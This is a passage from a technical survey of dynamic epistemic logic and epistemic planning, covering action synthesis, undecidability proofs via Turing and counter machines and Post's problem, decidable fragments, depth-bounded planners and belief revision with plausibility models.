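Galimullin and Kuijer illustrate synthesis with the goal p ∧ M_a q ∧ B_a r: p is true, and a considers q possible and believes r. By the laws above, this is achievable exactly when p ∧ M_a(q ∧ r) is true. They construct the action as an arrow update, which attaches conditions to the links between events. An equivalent event model has two events:

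- "Nothing happens" is the actual event and has no precondition.
- "r is announced" has the precondition r and is the only event that a considers possible.

The facts stay the same, so p is still true. Agent a now considers only r-worlds possible, so she believes r. At least one of those worlds is also a q-world, because before the two events she considered it possible that q and r were both true. The same two events work in every state where the goal is achievable.

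The method for longer goals has the same structure:

1. Write the goal as a list of alternative cases. In each case, some plain facts are true, and each agent considers certain things possible and believes one thing.
2. For each thing that an agent must consider possible, construct a smaller action that makes it true together with what she must believe.
3. Add a new event as the actual one. From there, let the agent consider only the smaller actions possible, and only in worlds where they succeed.
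4. Place the actions for the alternative cases side by side, and mark the actual event of each.

Because of the last step, the result may have several marked events. Suppose the goal is for agent a to know whether p is true, and the relations satisfy S5. A single marked event would have to be possible whether p is true or false. Agent a can't rule out the event that is actually happening, so if she was unsure about p before, she would still be unsure afterwards. Two marked events, "a learns that p is true" and "a learns that p is false", are enough if she can tell them apart. The facts then determine which one occurs, as when somebody checks whether a door is locked.

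In other cases, several of the marked events can be possible in the same world, and somebody has to choose the right one. Galimullin and Kuijer say that using several marked events "feels like cheating". Arrow updates never need more than one marked event. A single update can bring about the first case wherever that is possible and try the second case elsewhere.

In *A composable language for action models* (2014), French, Hales and Tay built on Hales's method to give a language for assembling complex actions from simpler ones. But the method can require a lot of computation. Van Ditmarsch reports a conjecture that with several agents, the time needed to decide formulas about refinements grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

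### Actions that nobody can perform

The event model for p ∧ M_a q ∧ B_a r also works if r is false. In that case nothing happens, but a thinks she has heard a true announcement of r, so the action deceives her. Under the laws, the goal B_a r on its own is always achievable, because an action can leave a with no worlds she considers possible, and she then believes everything.

Requiring the resulting relations to satisfy S5 rules out such actions, but it also makes the main law fail. Suppose a doesn't know whether p is true, and the goal is for her to consider it possible that she knows p and also possible that she doesn't. The right side of the law is true, because in a world she considers possible, one action would teach her p and another would teach her nothing. But the goal is contradictory in S5, since agents know whether they know something. Van Ditmarsch reports that logicians have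 found other laws for S5 and KD45.

If actions can change facts, the question becomes trivial, because any consistent goal is achievable from any state. In S5, for example, one can take a finite state where the goal is true and use its worlds as events, again keeping the agents' relations. The events have no preconditions, and each event's postcondition sets the facts as they are in the corresponding world. The result is bisimilar to the chosen state, whatever the starting state. Van Ditmarsch calls this unrestricted version "rather absurd". The father from section 1, for instance, could get the birthday present home and wrapped without his daughter finding out by performing the event in which this happens.

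Even without factual change, Hales's theorem guarantees only that a suitable event model exists, and there may be no real agent who can perform the synthesised action. An event's precondition may be something no agent knows, so there may be nobody who could tell agent a about it. A private message also requires a private channel.

Van Ditmarsch suggested a restriction that would help with part of this problem. In a uniform event model, each participating agent announces something she knows, and says the same thing in all events that she can't tell apart. For example, Anne and Bill each know one of two secret codes. Anne wants to pass hers to Cath and Bill wants to pass his to Dave, without anyone else learning either code. A uniform event model for this has four events, one for each combination of what Anne and Bill may say. Anne and Cath can't tell apart events that differ only in what Bill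 says, while Bill and Dave can't tell apart those that differ only in what Anne says.

In 2020, finding the laws of a logic that quantifies over uniform event models was an open problem. Even with such laws, someone would have to make sure that the private channels exist. A planner who chooses from a fixed list of available actions doesn't have to do this.

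## The planning problem is stated and found undecidable, 2011 to 2013

Around 2010, two groups independently used event models as the actions in a planning problem. Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, replaced the descriptions of the world in classical planning with epistemic states and its actions with event models. Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel (2010), in *Planning based on dynamic epistemic logic*, defined a similar problem with computer games in mind.

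An epistemic planning task has three parts:

- a starting epistemic state, with one or more worlds marked as actual
- a finite list of actions, each an event model with one or more events marked as the ones that may really occur
- a goal formula

An action is applicable if, at every marked world, at least one of its marked events can occur. After the update, the marked worlds are the old marked worlds paired with marked events. A solution is a sequence of actions, each applicable when it is performed, after which the goal is true at every marked world. A STRIPS task is the special case with a single world and one event per action.

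Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge had studied planning for epistemic goals in 2002, but their method needs a complete map of all states and the moves between them. The method runs in polynomial time in the size of this map, but Bolander points out that the map is often exponentially larger than the list of actions, and that with epistemic goals it is often infinite.

### The father's plan

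In the birthday example from section 1, the parcel is at office 1 or office 2, and the father doesn't know which. His daughter is at home. He wants to be at home with the wrapped parcel without her knowing that he has it. The version here combines one from Bolander's introduction with one from Bolander (2017), in *From Classical to Epistemic Planning*. The father has three kinds of action:

- He can go somewhere. This has one event, which everybody observes.
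- He can try to pick up the parcel. This has two marked events, "it is here and he takes it" and "it isn't here", and he can tell them apart.
- He can wrap the parcel if he has it.

The last two actions also have an unmarked event, "nothing happens". People in the same place see what he does, while anyone elsewhere considers only "nothing happens" possible. One solution has six steps:

| Step | Marked worlds afterwards | Can he tell them apart then? |
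|---|---|---|
| Start | At home, parcel at office 1; at home, parcel at office 2 | No |
| 1. Go to office 1 | At office 1, parcel there; at office 1, parcel at office 2 | No |
| 2. Try to pick it up | At office 1 with the parcel; at office 1, parcel at office 2 | Yes |
| 3. Go to office 2 | At office 2 with the parcel; at office 2, parcel there | Yes |
| 4. Try to pick it up | At office 2 with the parcel | Only one is left |
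| 5. Wrap it | At office 2 with the wrapped parcel | Only one is left |
| 6. Go home | At home with the wrapped parcel | Only one is left |

After step 4 there are two marked worlds, one for each place he could have found the parcel. They are bisimilar, so the planner can merge them.

From step 2 on, the state also contains two unmarked worlds, which are the only ones the daughter considers possible. In both, her father is wherever she knows he has gone, but the parcel is still at office 1 or office 2. So at the end she doesn't know that he has it, and the goal is true. (The model doesn't let her notice what he is carrying when he comes in.)

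If he goes home before wrapping the parcel, the plan fails because the daughter sees him wrap it. He can wrap it only if he has it, and she had ruled out every world where he has it. This leaves her with no worlds, so she believes everything, including that he has the parcel.

### Whose viewpoint

An observer who knows that the parcel is at office 2 marks only one world at the start, so "go to office 2, pick up the parcel, wrap it, go home" is a solution for her. It isn't a solution for the father, because in one of his two marked worlds the parcel isn't at office 2. When an S5 agent plans for himself, he marks every world he can't rule out. The goal is then true at all marked worlds exactly when he knows it is true, so a solution also guarantees that he will know he has succeeded.

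The marked events also depend on the viewpoint. Bolander and Andersen use a story from a psychological test for children. Sally leaves her marble in a basket and goes out, and Ann may then move it to a box. A child who sees Ann move it marks only the event "Ann moves the marble". Sally has to mark "Ann leaves it" as well. If she wants to know where the marble is, she can plan to look in the basket, although she can't say in advance what she will find.

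The goal can be required to hold only at the marked worlds in a state, not at every world. Bolander shows this in *Epistemic and doxastic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* with a tossed coin under a cup. I look at the coin and turn it over if it isn't showing the side I want. You watch, but you can't see the coin or whether I turn it. The goal was for me to know that the coin is showing the side I want and for you not to know it, and this is now true. But the state still needs unmarked worlds where the coin shows the other side, because you consider them possible, and the goal is false at those worlds.

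The planning problem also depends on who can perform the actions. In *DEL planning and some tractable cases* (2011), Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel distinguished three versions. In the first, any sequence of available events that reaches the goal is a solution. In the second, a single agent must be able to perform every event in the sequence. In the third, the agent fixes what she will do at certain moments, and the goal must be reached whatever events happen at the others. They equated the third version with Bolander and Andersen's multi-agent planning, but Bolander and Andersen asked only for a sequence that reaches the goal when nobody can interfere with it.

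### Branching, strong and weak plans

The six-step plan works without any feedback, which makes it a conformant plan. *A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2016) gives the example of a spy who doesn't know which of two neighbouring points on a hotel map she is at. Moving right and then up takes her to a safe place from either point, although neither move alone is certain to.

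But the father wastes two steps if the parcel is at office 1. A branching plan avoids this: "Go to office 1 and try to pick up the parcel. If you know you have it, wrap it and go home. Otherwise go to office 2, pick it up there, wrap it and go home." As in Levesque's work, the plan can branch only on something the planner will know at that point.

Branching plans can also be written as policies, which assign an action to each situation that may arise. The agent must know that the assigned action is applicable, and the policy must be uniform, meaning that it assigns the same action to situations the agent can't tell apart.

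Sometimes only a branching plan works. Suppose the father can't even attempt to collect the parcel at an office that doesn't have it. No fixed sequence of actions works, because collecting it at either office is inapplicable in one of his marked worlds. But he can phone an employee at office 1 and ask whether the parcel is there. This action has three marked events, "yes", "no" and "I don't know", whose preconditions depend on what the employee knows. The precondition of "yes" is that she knows the parcel is there. If the father knows that she knows whether it is there, he can rule out "I don't know" and plan to go to whichever office her answer indicates.

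A plan is strong if it reaches the goal however things turn out, and weak if it may succeed but may also fail. For example, trying office 1 and then going home, with or without the parcel, is a weak plan. Andersen, Bolander and Jensen (2013) draw this distinction for epistemic plans in *Don't Plan for the Unexpected*. The solutions that Bolander and Andersen define are strong. The results in the rest of this section are about sequences without branches.

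### One agent and two

For a single S5 agent who plans for herself, an epistemic state is a collection of groups of worlds. When she carries out the plan, she will know which group she is in, but she can't tell apart the worlds within it. Two worlds in the same group are duplicates if they have the same facts, and so are two identical groups. Merging all duplicates leaves only finitely many possible states. With one plain fact, there are 2 possible worlds, 3 possible groups and 7 possible states. With two facts, there are 4, 15 and 32,767.

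Bolander and Andersen concluded that the single-agent problem is decidable. A program can try all sequences of one action, then of two, and so on, recording the states they reach. Once adding another action leads to no new states, the record contains every state the agent can bring about, and if none of them meets the goal, there is no plan.

With two uncertain agents, each action can add another level of "knows that". We saw this with the generals' messages in section 2, but Bolander and Andersen give an example in which every message arrives. A philosopher has left his car lights on, so the battery is flat. His colleagues a and b don't know this, but it is common knowledge that if the lights are still on, the battery is flat. In each round he does one of three things:

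- He tells a that the lights are on.
- He tells b that the lights are on.
- He goes to the car and makes sure the lights are off.

Neither a nor b can tell whether he has spoken to the other or gone to the car. This is also common knowledge.

He first tells a, who now knows that the battery is flat. Then he tells b. She concludes that the lights are still on, so he can't have turned them off in the first round. He didn't speak to her in that round either, so he must have spoken to a. Therefore b knows that a knows about the battery. But a doesn't know this, because for all she knows he spent the second round at the car. If he tells her again that the lights are on, she can rule that out too:

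| Round | He tells | New knowledge about the flat battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a knows |
| 2 | b | b knows that a knows |
| 3 | a | a knows that b knows that a knows |
| 4 | b | b knows that a knows that b knows that a knows |

This continues without end, so the states keep growing even after the planner merges duplicates. The flat battery never becomes common knowledge, because some chain of uncertainties always leads to a world where the lights are off and the battery is fine. If the goal is to make it common knowledge, a program that tries longer and longer sequences of actions will never stop.

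### When states stay small

Even with several agents, states don't grow if at most one event in each action can occur at any given world, because each world then leads to at most one new world. Bolander and Andersen noted that planning is decidable under this condition, and that public announcements, observations and public changes of fact satisfy it.

Löwe and colleagues found another case, for actions that change no facts. If the preconditions are only about plain facts, the order of the actions makes no difference, because no action affects whether another can occur. They also showed that repeating an action has no effect if the agents' relations in the event model are transitive and no two events can occur at the same world, except that one event, "nothing happens", may always be possible. The telephone call that b may suspect, from section 1, is an example.

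When both conditions hold, the outcome depends only on which actions occur, not on how often or in what order. So with n available actions, the planner has to check at most 2ⁿ combinations.

Löwe and colleagues applied this to a scene based on the computer game *Thief*. A thief and a guard are in the same place, and neither knows that the other is there. Either may make a noise, either may see the other from behind, or the two may meet face to face. If the thief sees the guard from behind, the thief learns that there is a guard, while the guard thinks nothing has happened. The state never needs more than six worlds, whatever sequence of these five events occurs.

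### How a planning task can imitate a computer

Bolander and Andersen proved that the plan existence problem is undecidable in general. Their proof uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will halt. For each machine, they constructed a planning task that has a solution if and only if the machine halts.

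In their construction, each used cell of the tape is a world, and the worlds form a line. One S5 agent can't produce a line, because all the worlds she can't tell apart are equally close to each other. Two agents, a and b, can produce one if their uncertainty alternates, so that a can't tell the first world from the second, b can't tell the second from the third, and so on. An action writes a symbol by changing the facts at one world. If the machine needs another cell, the action pairs the last world in the line with two events, turning it into two worlds. The proof needs either a third agent or a goal that mentions common knowledge.

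It also needs actions that change facts, so planning might still have been decidable for actions that only inform people. In 2013, Aucher and Bolander showed in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* that it is undecidable for these actions too. They used a simpler machine, which has two counters and a numbered list of instructions. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, jump to another instruction, halt, or test a counter. If the tested counter is 0, the machine jumps to another instruction. Otherwise it subtracts 1 from the counter and continues with the next instruction. Marvin Minsky had shown in 1967 that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it halts.

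With two S5 agents, a and b, the encoding works like this:

1. The number n becomes a chain of n + 1 sections, each with three worlds. Agent a confuses the first world of a section with the second, b confuses the second with the third, and a confuses the third with the first world of the next section. A fact r, true only at the first world of each section, gives the chain a direction.
2. Three chains start from the actual world, one for the number of the current instruction and one for each counter. Three more facts show which chain a world belongs to.
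3. Statements about knowledge locate the worlds. Only at the last world of a chain does a know that r is false. The only other world where b considers that last world possible is the one before it, and so on back along the chain.
4. Each action carries out one instruction. To subtract 1, its preconditions leave out the last section of a counter's chain. To jump, it replaces the instruction chain with the right number of copies of its first section.
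5. The precondition of the marked event checks the instruction number and, if necessary, whether a counter is 0. Only the action for the machine's next step is therefore applicable.
6. The goal is that the current instruction is "halt".

Adding 1 is harder, because the action has to create a new section without changing any facts. Aucher and Bolander used the fact that the second and third worlds of a section differ only in their position, so a copy of one can replace the other. The action drops the last world of the chain and adds three copies of the world just before it and one copy of the world before that. One of the three copies replaces the dropped world, and the remaining copies form the new section.

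As a small example, take a machine with the instructions "0: add 1 to the first counter", "1: jump to 0" and "2: halt":

| | Instruction number | First counter | Second counter | Sections in the three chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| After the 1st action | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2, 2, 1 |
| After the 2nd action | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 2, 1 |
| After the 3rd action | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2, 3, 1 |

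This machine never reaches instruction 2, so the task has no solution, and the chain for the first counter grows forever. If instruction 1 were "jump to 2", the task would have a plan with two actions. An algorithm for the plan existence problem would therefore decide whether any given machine halts, which is impossible.

Aucher and Bolander also studied weaker conditions on knowledge and belief. Their results hold if there are at least two plain facts:

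| What holds for each agent | One agent | Two or more agents |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| What she knows is true | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| She knows what she knows | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Both of these | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| She knows what she knows and what she doesn't know | Decidable | Undecidable |
| All three (S5) | Decidable | Undecidable |

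For one agent, the difference comes from negative introspection, the principle that if she doesn't know something, she knows that she doesn't know it. Moore had dropped this principle in 1980. If she also knows what she knows, every statement about her knowledge can be rewritten with a modal depth of at most 1, so there are only finitely many different states. Without negative introspection, her accessibility relation can lead from one world to the next without leading back, so even a single agent's worlds can form a chain.

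### What a planner can still do

Although the problem is undecidable, a program that tries all action sequences in order of length will find a shortest plan whenever a plan exists. If there is none, the program may run forever, and no algorithm can recognise all such cases. There is also no general way to calculate from the task a maximum length for the shortest plan, because checking all sequences up to that length would then settle whether a plan exists.

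In some cases, such as the flat battery, one can still prove that no plan exists. Bolander and Andersen also argued that a planner in a working system would have a time limit anyway. But if the planner reaches that limit without finding a plan, the result doesn't show whether no plan exists or a longer search would have found one.

This result is compatible with two earlier ones that it may seem to contradict. Hales showed (section 5) that an algorithm can decide whether some event model without factual change achieves a goal. His planner may use any event model of this kind, whereas here the planner must build the result from a fixed list of event models. Wang and colleagues showed (section 3) that an algorithm can check formulas about repeated public announcements in a finite state. Aucher and Bolander's proof implies that no algorithm can do this for event models in general, which can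 keep adding worlds.

To recognise a high instruction number, the machines in the proof use actions whose preconditions nest "knows that" very deeply. Few everyday actions require this. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) proves that planning remains undecidable even when preconditions have modal depth 1, meaning that no "knows that" is nested inside another, and actions change no facts.

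## 2013 to 2026: which planning problems can be decided

A planner for a particular domain needs an algorithm only for the tasks that can arise there. After 2013, researchers therefore asked which features of actions make planning undecidable. Bolander, Charrier and colleagues (2020) collected the answers in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* and sorted them by the modal depth of the actions' preconditions and postconditions. A postcondition has a modal depth because it can set a fact to the truth value of any formula. For example, an action may put a student on a reminder list if and only if she doesn't know the exam date.

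### The border

This table combines their overview with a result from 2026.

| Preconditions | Changes of fact | One S5 agent | One agent without negative introspection | Two or more agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About plain facts | None | NP-complete | In PSPACE | In PSPACE |
| About plain facts | Depend on plain facts | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Modal depth 1 | None | NP-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable |
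| Modal depth 2 or more | None | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Modal depth 1 or more | Depend on plain facts | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Any | Depend on knowledge | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The problem in the first row is PSPACE-complete if there are no conditions on the agents' relations.

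Once actions can change facts, planning with preconditions of modal depth 1 is as hard as planning with deeper ones. For example, three simpler actions can replace an action with the precondition K_a K_b p. The first sets a new fact q to the truth value of K_b p, the second sets a new fact r to the truth value of K_a q, and the third is the original action with the precondition r. Further new facts force the three actions to occur in this order.

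Undecidability can also arise within a single domain. In 2018, Sébastien Lê Cong, Sophie Pinchinat and François Schwarzentruber described a domain with two S5 agents, six plain facts, three actions and a fixed goal. No algorithm can decide, for every starting state, whether a plan exists.

If actions can't change facts, they can't store the truth value of K_b p in one, so the depth of the preconditions might still matter. Tristan Charrier and colleagues proved in 2016 that planning is undecidable with preconditions of depth 2, but the case of depth 1 stayed open for another ten years.

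Planning is much easier when states can't grow, for example when at most one event of each action can occur at any given world. It is then NP-complete if actions can't change facts and PSPACE-complete, like classical planning, if they can. These results hold for any number of agents and for preconditions of any depth.

A number puzzle shows why. Anne has an even number and Bill an odd one, both between 0 and 6, and they know the numbers are consecutive. Each may only say whether they know the other's number. Suppose Anne has 2 and Bill has 1. Anne says she doesn't know Bill's number. She therefore can't have 0, so Bill now knows she has 2. When he says he knows her number, she can work out that he has 1. An announcement that deletes no worlds is useless, so no plan needs more announcements than there are worlds. If the numbers only go up to 2, there are two worlds and nothing the players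 can truthfully say deletes either of them, so there is no plan.

Limiting the length of the plan also makes the problem decidable. Deciding whether a plan with at most a given number of actions exists is PSPACE-complete if that number counts towards the size of the task.

Bolander and colleagues concluded that undecidability needs two ingredients, states that grow and preconditions that test knowledge. Public announcements about knowledge don't make states grow, and actions with purely factual conditions don't test knowledge, so each kind is decidable by itself. Together they are undecidable, because they can imitate an action whose precondition ψ is about knowledge:

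1. An action makes two copies of every world, one where a new fact q is true and one where it is false.
2. Somebody publicly announces "q is true if and only if ψ is", which deletes the wrong copy of each world.
3. The original action follows, with q as its precondition.

### Plans as words that an automaton can read

Planning is decidable if preconditions and postconditions are only about plain facts, even though there may be infinitely many states. The generals' messages from section 2 are an example with infinitely many states. In the version that Bolander and colleagues use, each message has two possible events. The messenger either arrives, which is possible only if he is with the sender and the attack is on, or the enemy captures him. The sender can't tell which has happened. Each delivery adds another world to the state, without limit.

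Quan Yu, Ximing Wen and Yongmei Liu proved decidability in 2013. Guillaume Aucher, Bastien Maubert and Pinchinat gave another proof in 2014, in *Automata Techniques for Epistemic Protocol Synthesis*, which treats a history as a word. Its first letter is the starting world and each later letter is an event. An automaton reads such a word one letter at a time and accepts or rejects it, using only a fixed, finite memory. The method builds the following automata:

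1. One accepts exactly the possible histories. It only has to remember which facts are true now, since these determine which events can come next. For the generals, it remembers whether the attack is on and whether the messenger is with a, with b or captured.
2. For each agent, one reads two histories side by side and accepts if the agent can't tell them apart. It compares them letter by letter, just as product update does.
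3. One accepts the histories after which the goal is true. Take the goal "b knows that the attack is on". An automaton can accept every history that b confuses with some history where the attack is off. Swapping acceptance and rejection then gives the histories after which b knows that it is on. Nested knowledge requires repeating this step.
4. The last accepts the histories that also start in the actual world and contain only events the planner can choose. These are exactly the plans.

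There is a plan if and only if the last automaton accepts at least one word, which is easy to check. The same automaton shows whether there are infinitely many plans and which is shortest, or which has the lowest total weight if the actions are weighted. But each "knows that" in the goal can make the automata exponentially larger, so the running time of the known algorithms grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

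The method can also synthesise protocols. The goal is then a statement about a whole course of events, such as "a will eventually know p, and b never will", written in a temporal logic of knowledge. The resulting protocol permits only some of the possible continuations at each point.

This works only if no action depends on what anybody knows. That excludes the father's telephone call in section 6, where the employee says "yes" only if she knows that the parcel is there, and "nobody knows whether she is dirty" in the muddy children puzzle. When a precondition mentions knowledge, whether an event can occur also depends on other histories, so remembering the current facts is no longer enough.

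A simpler method works when actions change no facts and their preconditions are about plain facts. The order of the actions then makes no difference, as Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel had noted. For a goal of modal depth d, repeating an action more than nᵈ times also makes no difference, where n is the size of the action. A planner therefore only has to choose how often to perform each action. It can check each choice without writing out the resulting state, which may be enormous, so the problem is in PSPACE.

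### Knowledge tests of depth 1

In April 2026, Achilleos proved that the open case, depth 1 without factual change, is undecidable. The proof uses a problem that Emil Post showed to be undecidable in 1946. Given some blocks, each with one string of 0s and 1s on top and another below, the problem is to decide whether some sequence of blocks, with repeats allowed, has the same combined string on top as below.

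Take a block A with 01 above 0, and a block B with 1 above 11. The sequence A, B gives 011 on both sides. The corresponding plan first builds the two strings and then deletes them symbol by symbol:

| Action | Top string | Bottom string |
|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | empty |
| Add block A | 01 | 0 |
| Add block B | 011 | 011 |
| End the first stage | 011 | 011 |
| Delete 1 from both | 01 | 01 |
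| Delete 1 from both | 0 | 0 |
| Delete 0 from both | empty | empty |

The simplest version has one agent and no condition on her relation. Two chains of worlds start from the actual world, one for each string, with one world per symbol. During the first stage, each chain ends in a small store containing a 0-world and a 1-world. To add a block, an action copies the required worlds out of the store, links them to the end of the chain and puts a copy of the store after them.

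The preconditions must identify the end of a chain of any length using only formulas of depth 1, which describe worlds at most one step away. Achilleos solved this with marker worlds. Every world in the store leads to a marker called "loop", and the last symbol before the store leads to a marker called "end" but not to "loop". The depth-1 formula "she considers 'end' possible, but not 'loop'" therefore identifies the last symbol. In the second stage, the last symbol is the world from which no further symbol is reachable in one step.

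The two stages must also stay in order, although no action can change a fact to record which stage has begun. The proof keeps them in order by using the principle that if facts never change, an agent who knows something about plain facts will always know it. A block can be added only while the agent considers it possible that a "first stage" marker fact is true. The action that ends the first stage rules out this possibility, so from then on she knows that the marker is false, and no more blocks can be added.

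Mistakes are permanent for the same reason. If a plan applies the action for deleting a 1 to a string that ends in 0 or is empty, the action cuts the link from the end of that string's chain to a "not failed" marker. The goal requires this link and nothing can restore it, so a plan exists if and only if the blocks can produce matching strings.

With two S5 agents, every link works in both directions, so a chain no longer has an obvious beginning and end. Achilleos alternated the agents' uncertainty along the chain, as earlier proofs had done, and put a separator after each symbol so that every symbol has the same pattern. The markers also need separate copies, because a shared marker would connect worlds that should stay unconnected.

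With one agent, whether planning can be decided depends on negative introspection. Achilleos adapted the proof to an agent who knows only truths and knows what she knows, but may not know when she doesn't know something. This version puts new symbols in front of the old ones because otherwise, by transitivity, each symbol would lead to everything the store leads to, and preconditions couldn't distinguish the symbols.

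If she does have negative introspection, the problem is NP-complete. For an S5 agent, worlds with the same facts are duplicates, so actions can only delete worlds. No plan therefore needs more actions than there are worlds. The problem is still hard because choosing which worlds to delete can be like choosing truth values for the variables of a complicated formula.

Achilleos suggested that modal depth may be the wrong measure of difficulty, since other restrictions do make planning decidable. The proof depends on actions in which several events can occur at the same world, without which the chains couldn't grow.

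### Limiting what agents can know about each other

The undecidability proofs for several S5 agents build long chains in which a is uncertain about b's uncertainty about a's uncertainty, and so on. Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning*, tried to prevent such chains without restricting preconditions or postconditions. They added an axiom to S5, called commutativity:

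K_i K_j φ → K_j K_i φ

The axiom is that if i knows that j knows φ, then j knows that i knows φ. It suits close-knit, cooperative groups whose members act and communicate where the others can observe them.

With this axiom, two levels of knowledge are enough for common knowledge between two agents. Suppose a knows that b knows φ. By introspection, a also knows that b knows that b knows φ. By the axiom, b then knows that a knows that b knows φ. Repeating these steps gives every further level. With n agents, n levels are enough, one for each agent.

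An action can turn a state that satisfies the axiom into one that doesn't. Burigana and colleagues accept a plan only if every state along the way satisfies it. This rules out the generals' first message, because when it arrives, b knows that a knows about the attack, but a doesn't know that b knows. A planner that follows this rule therefore reports that there is no plan.

Some secrets are still possible. Section 1's telephone call, which b may suspect, satisfies the axiom because b knows only what is true in all three worlds, and a knows those things too. But a plan can't let b find out what a knows about the exam result while a remains unaware that b knows the result.

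Burigana and colleagues also studied two weaker axioms for more loosely organised groups. One repeats the pair of agents b times on each side, for some b greater than 1. With b = 2 it reads K_i K_j K_i K_j φ → K_j K_i K_j K_i φ, which allows the generals two messages and rules out the third. The other allows reordering only for sequences of a fixed number of different agents, for example K_a K_b K_c φ → K_c K_a K_b φ. They reported these results:

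| Axiom | Two agents | Three or more agents |
|---|---|---|
| Commutativity | Decidable | Decidable |
| Commutativity for repeated pairs | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Commutativity for longer sequences of different agents | Does not apply | Decidable |

The argument for decidability has a gap. In a state that obeys the main axiom, any two connected worlds are at most n steps apart, where n is the number of agents. Burigana and colleagues inferred that, once duplicate worlds are merged, the numbers of agents and plain facts limit the size of a state, so a planner has only finitely many states to search. The bound on distance doesn't establish this, because worlds can be close together without being duplicates.

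Suppose a and b each have a number from 1 to 100. Each knows only their own number, and every combination is possible. The only plain fact, p, is that a's number is not larger than b's. The axiom holds, because "a knows that b knows φ" is true only if φ is true in all 10,000 worlds, and the same goes for "b knows that a knows φ". Yet statements about knowledge can tell all these worlds apart:

- a's number is 1 if and only if she knows p.
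- b's number is 1 if and only if he knows that p is true only if a knows p.
- a's number is 2 if and only if she doesn't know p but knows that if p is false, b's number is 1.

Each further number can be described in the same way, so no two worlds are duplicates. Larger numbers therefore give arbitrarily large states, even with only two agents and one fact. The theorem may still be true, but this proof doesn't establish it. The decidability results for the weaker axioms rely on similar reasoning, and the example obeys those axioms too. The undecidability result doesn't depend on this reasoning, since its proof translates the two-counter machines from section 6 into planning tasks.

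### Limiting how deeply the planner reasons

Another approach limits the planner rather than the agents or actions. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) describes a planner that considers knowledge only up to a chosen modal depth b. After each action, it replaces the state with a smallest one that satisfies the same formulas up to that depth. For example, if p is true everywhere in a chain of b steps, a single world that leads to itself can replace the chain.

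This simplification can lose information that later actions need. If two states agree up to depth b, then after an action of depth m they are only certain to agree up to depth b − m. The planner therefore keeps track of how far it can trust each state:

1. It starts with b equal to the modal depth of the goal and tries plans in order of length.
2. After each action, it simplifies the state and records whether the result is still bisimilar to the real one.
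3. As long as it is, the full depth b remains available. Once it isn't, each further action reduces the reliable depth by that action's own depth.
4. The planner abandons a line of action when the reliable depth would fall below the depth of the goal.
5. If it has no lines left to try and hasn't found a plan, it increases b by 1 and searches again.

Suppose the goal and all actions have depth 1, and b is 3. After the first simplification that loses information, the planner can take two more actions, which reduce the reliable depth to 2 and then to 1. It stops there because after a third action it couldn't reliably check whether the goal is true.

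Any plan the algorithm returns solves the original task, not just the version with simplified states. If a task has a plan, the algorithm will find one once b is large enough. For a fixed b, the problem is complete for the class of problems solvable in time given by a tower of b + 1 exponentials. The running time grows steeply with the number of agents and plain facts, but if both are small and fixed, it is polynomial in the size of the task.

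A version of the algorithm also stores the states it has already visited. To make this efficient, Bolander and colleagues defined the simplification so that any two states that agree up to depth b produce identical results. The planner can then detect a repeated state without comparing states world by world.

In general, this approach cannot show that no plan exists. If a search with a fixed b fails, there may still be a plan that requires deeper reasoning, and if the planner keeps increasing b, it may run forever. Actions whose preconditions and postconditions are about plain facts are an exception. They have depth 0, so the reliable depth never falls, and there are only finitely many simplified states. A search at the depth of the goal that records the states it has visited will therefore find a plan or show that there is none.

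## Goals about belief, where agents can be wrong, from 2012

An examiner might want a student to believe that she passed even though she failed. He can't state this as a goal about knowledge, because an agent can only know what is true. If the facts don't change, an agent who knows that p is true never has to give up that knowledge, but an agent who only believes it may find out that she was wrong. A planner then needs a rule for what she will believe instead.

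### When a mistaken agent learns the truth

Product update has no such rule. Take the student from section 1 who has failed but feels sure that she passed. World 0 is the actual one, but she considers only world 1 possible, as KD45 allows. The examiner now announces that she failed:

1. This deletes world 1, because the announcement is false there.
2. World 0 remains, but she had already ruled it out, so she now considers no world possible.
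3. She therefore believes everything, including both that she failed and that she passed.

Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024) point out in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision* that the same happens whenever an agent with a false belief checks the fact for herself. The usual repair, which dates from around 2005, is to rank the worlds by plausibility. Some planners instead keep KD45 and add a separate revision step (section 10). Engesser and colleagues track which facts each agent is observing.

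### Ranking the possibilities

A plausibility model has two relations for each agent. One links the worlds she can't tell apart, as in S5, and the other ranks them by plausibility, with ties allowed. Knowledge still depends only on the first relation. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds among those she can't tell apart from the actual one.

In such a model, the overconfident student can't tell worlds 0 and 1 apart, but she finds world 1 more plausible. When the announcement deletes world 1, world 0 becomes the most plausible left, and she believes that she failed. She always has at least one possible world left, because she never rules out the actual world and a true announcement never deletes it.

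Deleting worlds is suitable only for information that is certain. Less certain information calls for an upgrade, which changes the ranking but deletes nothing. There are two well-known rules:

- A radical upgrade, or lexicographic revision, moves all the worlds where the new information is true above all the others. Within each group the order stays the same.
- A conservative upgrade, or natural revision, moves only the most plausible of the worlds where the information is true to the top. The order of the rest stays the same.

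Suppose the father from section 6 thinks that his parcel is most likely at office 1, less likely at office 2 and least likely at office 3. A neighbour tells him that it isn't at office 1, and later that it isn't at office 2. His ranking of the offices changes like this:

| | Radical upgrade | Conservative upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| After "it isn't at office 1" | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 1, 3 |
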